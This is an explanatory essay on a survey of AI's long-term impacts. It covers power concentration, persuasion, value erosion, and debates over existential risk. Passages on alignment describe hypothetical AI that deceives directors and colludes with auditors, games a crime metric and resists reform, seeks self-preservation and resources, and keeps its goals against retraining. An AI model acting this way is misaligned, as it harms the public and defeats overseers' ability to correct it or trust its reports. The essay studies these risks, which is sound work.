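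Models with downloadable weights are one reason a monopoly looks less likely. They perform about as well as the best closed models on several valuable tasks and cost much less, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Many customers still pay several times as much for closed models, partly because switching is expensive. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply chains, reports that Chinese open-weight models had about 66 percent of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models. Switching is unusually easy on OpenRouter, so its data probably make the market look more competitive than it is.

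Computing power is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Giving away a model doesn't provide others with the data centres needed to run millions of copies of it. Barr adds that AI's ability to speed up AI research could give the leaders an unprecedented advantage. If so, the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic might eventually reverse the trend towards more competition among model developers.

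Clarke and Whittlestone see a real possibility that inequality and concentration of power will become more extreme than they are today if current trends continue, but they find little analysis of how long this would last. That still seems right, although the feedback loop they feared has been weaker among model developers than among data centre owners. They suggest studying remedies such as wider ownership of companies and land, and a windfall clause, in which AI companies commit in advance to share extraordinary profits.

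### What people know and whom they trust

People can only counter a concentration of power, a pandemic or most other large threats if they notice them. Clarke and Whittlestone hope that AI will help people do so. Researchers have already used machine learning to predict how Covid-19 would spread, and better systems could give earlier warning of the next outbreak. AI monitoring might let countries prove to each other that their riskiest biology laboratories are safe. Reasoning tools could also help people make progress on hard problems such as ethics and group decisions.

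Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, suggest a more everyday benefit. An AI assistant could put a patient or client at less of a disadvantage by explaining a doctor's or lawyer's jargon, checking the advice for conflicts of interest and proposing questions to ask.

Clarke and Whittlestone worry that social media recommendation algorithms may already be making people more polarised, and that AI can produce convincing falsehoods cheaply. They also expect persuasion tools that adapt their arguments to each user. Such tools can do good, and one example in the survey is a *New York Times* chatbot that helped readers talk to friends who didn't want a Covid-19 vaccine. But if many groups used them at once, society could split into communities that no longer talk to each other, even if nobody meant to deceive anyone. People who knew about these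 tools and falsehoods might stop trusting any source, including reliable ones, which could lead to many deaths in a pandemic worse than Covid-19.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments in which 19 language models argued about 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 participants. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27 percent more persuasive. These figures compare versions of the AI with each other and don't measure how many participants changed their minds. Where these methods made the models more persuasive, they also made the models' claims less accurate.

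Adapting arguments to the individual mattered less than training and instructions, which counts against part of the survey's account. If the same arguments work on almost everyone, persuasion tools may do less to split society into separate communities, but one misleading campaign could reach far more people. Marchal and colleagues also worry about uniformity, because if most people rely on AI systems with similar training, they may all come to frame problems and weigh evidence in the same way. False reports could also spread between systems. For instance, one agent might mistake a fictional story about a company's collapse for news and report it, and others might repeat the report until it seemed to have several independent sources.

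Clarke and Whittlestone see more reasons for concern than for optimism in this area. The persuasion experiments support the concern about accuracy but cannot show whether the damage would last for generations. A misled society can recover unless it first makes an irreversible decision or a ruler uses the same tools to prevent recovery.

### Competition and control of the future

Even well-informed people may be unable to get the future they want. Clarke and Whittlestone argue that competition has shaped history more than deliberate choice has. If a technology or institution gives its users an advantage, it spreads, whether or not people like the results. For example, farming societies grew larger than hunter-gatherer societies and gradually killed them off.

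Clarke and Whittlestone's most detailed example is Japan in the Tokugawa period. The country largely eliminated firearms, and a social order dominated by samurai lasted for more than 200 years. After 1853, the threat of Western colonisation forced Japan to adopt firearms again, along with Western customs its elite had not wanted. The example also shows that a society can resist competition for two centuries when no stronger rival threatens it.

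AI might give people more control over the future. If it helped rivals make credible promises, they could spend less on arms races and more on things they value. It might also act as a "Socratic" assistant that points out weak arguments and biases before people make decisions they cannot undo. Clarke and Whittlestone add that more human control isn't necessarily good, because that depends on whose values win, and even a dictator's permanent rule would count as human control.

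Humans could lose control if AI systems pursue goals that nobody intended. Developers train a neural network by adjusting its parameters until it scores well on some measure, but several goals can produce the same high score. For example, a company might train a system to further its interests and end up with one that maximises quarterly revenue. The difference would hardly matter at first, but later the system might collude with the auditors and deceive the directors. The challenge of building systems that reliably do what their designers intend is called the alignment problem.

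Clarke and Whittlestone explain the danger of AI systems that run law enforcement and have learned to reduce *reported* crime. Reported crime can fall much more than real crime if residents report a smaller share of it. In an invented example, a city has 1,000 crimes in the first year and residents report 60 percent of them, or 600. In the second year it has 900 crimes and residents report only 40 percent, or 360. Reported crime has fallen by 40 percent but real crime by only 10 percent. If residents had still reported 60 percent, there would have been 540 reports, so the fall in crime explains only 60 of the 240 fewer reports. The lower reporting rate explains the other 180.

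The system could keep improving its score while the city became more dangerous. If crime went back up to 1,000 and residents reported only 30 percent, there would be 300 reports, which would look like further progress. If a new mayor then made it easier to complain, reported crime would rise. The system learned to prevent that, so a sufficiently capable one might try to stop the reform. By then the city might also have too few trained officers to manage without it. The numbers show only how a bad measure misleads people. Whether the system would resist correction depends on what goal it learned, and the example assumes the worst case.

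In 2022 Clarke and Whittlestone wrote that such failures looked like "amusing anecdotes" because AI systems didn't yet make many important decisions. The failures have become harder to dismiss as models do more real work. The repeated training runs in Owen and Bye's experiment resemble the policing example, because the models' scores improved by luck without their methods getting better.

There is also evidence that AI can help fix these problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But people already knew how to measure these failures. In the policing example, the city would first need a way to count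 unreported crimes.

Competition could also make the future worse even if every AI system does what its designers intend. Clarke and Whittlestone call this value erosion. A worker who gives up family and play may get ahead of one who doesn't, and a country may spend less on schools to buy weapons. Today this has a limit, because people need some minimum of well-being to keep competing. Digital people might have no such limit, and competition could push them to edit their preferences until they cared only about being productive. This version of the argument depends on conscious simulations being possible, so it is much more speculative than the one about alignment.

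Clarke and Whittlestone conclude that humanity could gain control over its future or lose the chance to do so. They think the outcome depends largely on progress in alignment, who gets powerful AI first, and how those people use it. Preventing value erosion would require restraining competition. A single unchallenged power could do that, but this would be the concentration of power they fear. Hadshar accepts that a sole AI developer would have less reason to skimp on safety, but argues that regulation and international coordination could reduce the danger without giving anyone that much power.

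## How researchers used the survey and where they disagree with it

When Clarke posted the longer version of *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* on the EA Forum, a doctoral student who studied AI in criminal justice left a substantial and very favourable comment. The student welcomed the point that AI can have long-term impacts without AGI, which they considered a major blind spot in AI safety, and thought that power and inequality might be the most important area. They suggested that effective altruists neglect it because many dislike anything that resembles social justice and most come from backgrounds that this kind of inequality is unlikely to hurt. These are one person's impressions, but they fit Clarke and Whittlestone's remark that they found little analysis of how long such inequality would last.

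Matthijs Maas used the survey in *Advanced AI Governance* (2023), a much larger literature review that sorts several hundred works on how to govern advanced AI. One sentence lists long-term impacts on "science, cooperation, power, epistemics, and values", which are the survey's five areas, and cites the survey in a note. Maas adopts the categories without assessing the survey's arguments, and warns readers that including a work does not mean endorsing it. He is also one of the ten people Clarke and Whittlestone thank for comments on their draft, so his use of the categories does not show that they had spread far beyond the pair's own circle.

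The sentence also makes the survey seem narrower than it is. Maas puts the five areas under indirect contributions to existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. But Maas separately lists direct routes to catastrophe, including a gradual loss of control to AI, permanent totalitarian rule and conflict between AI systems, and Clarke and Whittlestone discuss all three. Their survey also covers benefits.

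Dafoe's *AI Governance*, the opening chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, cites Whittlestone and Clarke for their companion chapter in the same handbook, not for the survey. The influence ran mostly from Dafoe to the survey, which borrows the term "value erosion from competition" from one of Dafoe's earlier posts. Dafoe groups the extreme risks into inequality and authoritarianism, great-power war, loss of control, and value erosion. These overlap heavily with the survey's areas, partly because Clarke and Whittlestone had read the same work.

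### Whether misaligned AI outweighs the other dangers

Many researchers who study existential risk think the largest danger by far is that an AI system with the wrong goals takes control from humans. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, traces this view largely to two claims that Nick Bostrom developed. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal, so making a system smarter does not by itself make its goals better. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that a very intelligent system would try to preserve itself and remove obstacles, possibly including humans, whatever its final goal was.

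In a thought experiment attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, someone asks an AI system to solve the Riemann hypothesis, and it takes over the earth's resources to build supercomputers for the task. The system would endanger humanity even though nobody had given it a hostile goal.

The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at one in ten over the coming century. This is a personal judgement, as there is no record of past cases to calculate a frequency from. Clarke and Whittlestone neither accept nor reject such estimates.

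Even if Ord is right, other dangers may deserve attention. Suppose misaligned AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and engineered pathogens have a 1 percent chance. A research programme that removes a hundredth of the first risk lowers it by 0.1 percentage points, while one that removes a fifth of the second lowers it by 0.2 points. It would then be better to work on the smaller risk. People who want to put nearly everything into alignment therefore need to show that the problem is tractable as well as large.

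Tests of whether more capable systems keep the goals their developers intended would help settle how large the risk from misaligned AI is. If alignment methods kept working as systems became much more powerful, that risk would look like a smaller part of the total. If systems began to resist correction in real use, the case for putting it first would be much stronger.

### Harms that build up

Other researchers doubt that a catastrophe needs one dominant cause. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) appeared at the same conference as the survey and does not cite it. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen use Ord's idea of an existential risk factor, which might not destroy humanity by itself but makes a catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond. For example, a war between great powers might leave most people alive but push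 the countries involved to build and use more dangerous weapons.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI is already having effects that could increase existential risk. Social media algorithms may make voters more polarised, so their representatives in parliament become less willing to compromise and laws against other dangers stall. Fear of losing an AI arms race may lead governments to neglect safety and to spend money on AI rather than on preventing pandemics. In their diagram of these connections, tension between states affects more sources of existential risk than any other factor, while surveillance leads only to stable repressive regimes. They suggest that tension between states may therefore deserve the most research, but call such conclusions highly uncertain. The diagram doesn't show how strong the connections are, so surveillance could still be the greater danger.

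Kasirzadeh goes further and proposes an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which ordinary harms from AI, such as misinformation, loss of privacy and economic instability, slowly wear down a society's ability to recover until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total does great damage. Researchers sometimes call several crises that make each other worse a "polycrisis".

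The forum version of the survey says that each pathway could be enough by itself, whereas the accumulative view doesn't require any of them to be. Clarke and Whittlestone say that trends in inequality could combine, but they don't develop the idea across all five areas.

The main difficulty for the accumulative view is that societies also repair themselves. Voters can learn to distrust fake videos, and regulators can tighten the rules after a software failure at a bank. Small harms lead to collapse only if they do damage faster than people can fix it. Kasirzadeh also leaves the value of the critical threshold to other work. Without that value, it is hard to tell whether a given harm brings collapse closer or is a problem that people will solve. The accumulative view would gain support if countries took longer and longer to recover from similar cyberattacks or epidemics as AI spread, provided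 that nothing else explained the delay, and would lose some if they recovered as quickly as before.

People might also lose influence bit by bit, without a collapse, because economies and governments no longer need them. Researchers now often call this gradual disempowerment. It resembles the survey's scenario in which labour's share of income falls towards zero, but it does not require a small group to end up in charge.

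A common objection is that technology and competition have made life better over the long run, so there is little reason to expect them to make it worse now. Dafoe replies that life did not obviously improve after the invention of farming. It did improve after the Industrial Revolution, but perhaps because machines made human workers more productive, and countries needed educated and free citizens to become rich and powerful. If AI replaces workers instead of making them more productive, that reason for treating people well becomes weaker.

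Dafoe is unsure whether it helps that such a change would be slow. People would have more time to notice and coordinate, but they might never feel enough urgency to act. The argument would look weaker if wages and political rights did not decline in countries where AI did most of the work, and stronger if governments there became less responsive to their citizens, as some have when oil rather than taxes funds the state.

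### The objection from present harms

Some critics think that discussing the far future draws attention away from people whom AI is hurting today. Time, money and political attention are limited, so a regulator who spends a year preparing for superintelligence has less time to investigate a biased hiring system. Kasirzadeh describes a deep split between researchers who study existential risk and those who study AI's ethical and social harms. Some in the second group regard longtermism and effective altruism as a distraction or as a problem in themselves. On the other side, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about existential risk, said in 2023 that his concerns were different from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, and that hers were not existentially serious.

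This objection is harder to make against the survey because many of its examples are present harms, including the surveillance of Uighurs and discrimination against marginalised groups. But it still applies to how the survey selects them. If a faulty algorithm sends an innocent person to prison for ten years, that counts as a long-term impact only if it contributes to something much more lasting, such as an entrenched inequality. The survey isn't meant for deciding what matters about AI, but a reader who used it that way would overlook the prisoner. The forum commenter thought researchers often miss such cases anyway, because they happen out of public view to people who cannot publicise them.

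Dafoe considers the conflict between the two groups unhelpful and often misplaced, because they want much of the same work done. He recommends "scalable governance", meaning solutions to today's problems that will also help with more extreme ones. For instance, an independent audit of a policing system could protect suspects now and give regulators practice for more powerful systems. Some of the work does not overlap, however. Testing whether future models could help build a pathogen does little for someone misidentified by a facial recognition system.

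Present crises can also distract from longer-term risks. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen mention warnings that Covid-19 drew attention away from climate change and nuclear proliferation. Budgets and legislative records would help show whether concern about the far future takes resources from work on present harms. The critics would have a strong case if funding for work on discrimination fell whenever funding for existential risk rose, and a weaker one if both grew together. Even then, work on present harms might have grown faster without the concern about existential risk.

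### Whether AI short of AGI is enough

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen agree with Clarke and Whittlestone that AI can affect the far future without reaching AGI. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen base their argument mostly on systems that existed in 2022 or that developers already had a clear path to building. Kasirzadeh describes a conventional view that ties existential risk to AI that at least matches human intelligence, but adds that an extremely dangerous narrow system could play the same role.

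The claim that only AGI could matter for centuries would be hard to defend, because farming and the steam engine had very lasting effects and neither is intelligent. It is easier to defend the claim that weaker AI could have such effects but accounts for only a small part of the total risk. Showing that recommendation algorithms make politics more polarised does not refute this second claim, because the resulting increase in existential risk might be tiny.

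Evidence from surveillance could help test whether AI well short of AGI can entrench a regime. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite research by Steven Feldstein, who found that AI surveillance was spreading faster and to more countries than experts had commonly understood, in democracies as well as autocracies. His finding shows how widely governments acquired the technology, but not whether it kept any of them in power. A better test would compare autocracies that adopted it early with similar ones that did not. If the early adopters survived protests and economic crises much more often, that would suggest AI well short of AGI can entrench a regime. If they fell just as often, that would support the view that only much more capable AI could do this.

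### Judging the pathways separately

The survey's five areas make a large subject easier to read about, but they can hide how one pathway affects another. Suppose a dangerous pandemic has a 10 percent chance of starting in a given period, and a 10 percent chance of becoming a global catastrophe if it starts. The total risk is 1 percent. If AI doubles the first figure by making pathogens easier to build, or the second by spreading distrust of health advice, the risk rises to 2 percent. Somebody who studied these effects separately and added them together would expect a risk of 3 percent, but with both it is 20 percent of 20 percent, or 4 percent.

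Benefits also interact. An early warning system that finds outbreaks sooner is worth more when outbreaks are more common, but less when nobody believes its warnings. The numbers above are invented, and real interactions could be much weaker or much stronger.

Dafoe gives a reason to expect misaligned AI and concentrated power to interact strongly. Societies already struggle to control armies, companies and political parties, and sometimes fail, as when officers stage a coup. As AI makes some of these organisations more powerful, controlling the AI and controlling the organisation may become a single problem. A company that escapes regulation could deploy a system it does not understand, which could then help it escape further regulation.

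Studying the pathways separately is still useful, since researchers have to understand each one before working out how they combine. But adding up separate estimates can be seriously misleading. Detailed histories of past crises would help show how much this matters. For example, if misinformation and a weak government had together made a pandemic far deadlier than their separate effects would add up to, researchers would need to model the pathways together. The survey's approach would lose little if the effects were mostly additive.

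### Whether the effects last or wash out

Clarke and Whittlestone raise this problem themselves when they discuss AI that helps people reason about ethics. Such a tool might bring forward a moral insight that people would have reached soon anyway, just as someone else would soon have invented the light bulb without Edison. The tool's effect would then "wash out". They make an exception for insights that arrive before an irreversible decision, for example about global institutions or the environments in which digital people live.

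An effect can also disappear because people reverse it. If a condition such as a regime has the same chance *p* of ending every year, its chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table is an illustration and does not describe any actual regime.

| Yearly chance of reversal | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Years until it is as likely as not to have ended |
|---|---|---|---|
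| 5% | 0.6% | almost zero | 14 |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 693 |

Small differences in the yearly chance of falling therefore matter a great deal. A regime with only a 1 percent chance of falling in any year seems very stable, but it will probably not last a century. To have a 90 percent chance of lasting that long, its yearly chance of falling would have to be about 0.1 percent. This favours the view that most effects will fade over time.

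Uncertainty about the yearly chance that a regime ends supports the view that AI could have lasting effects. Suppose someone thinks this chance is equally likely to be 5 percent or 0.1 percent. The regime's chance of lasting a century is 0.6 percent under the first figure and 90 percent under the second, so its overall chance is about 46 percent. Averaging the yearly figures first, to get 2.55 percent, would wrongly put it at only 8 percent. Anyone who takes seriously the possibility that AI could make a regime extremely stable should therefore think lasting effects much more likely than the average yearly figure suggests.

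The calculation assumes that a regime's chance of ending is the same every year. That chance might fall as the regime eliminates its opponents, or rise when the founder dies or a stronger rival appears, as happened to Tokugawa Japan. A regime that controlled the whole world would have no foreign rivals, which is one reason it might last longer than any national dictatorship. Unlike all of these regimes, extinction is irreversible.

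Clarke and Whittlestone also argue that AI systems could keep pursuing the same goals for much longer than human successors would. But developers currently replace their models often, and each replacement could change the goals, deliberately or by mistake. Evidence that systems passed on their goals even when developers tried to change those goals would support Clarke and Whittlestone's argument. If new governments could easily retrain or switch off the systems they inherited, an AI-supported regime would probably be no more permanent than an ordinary one.
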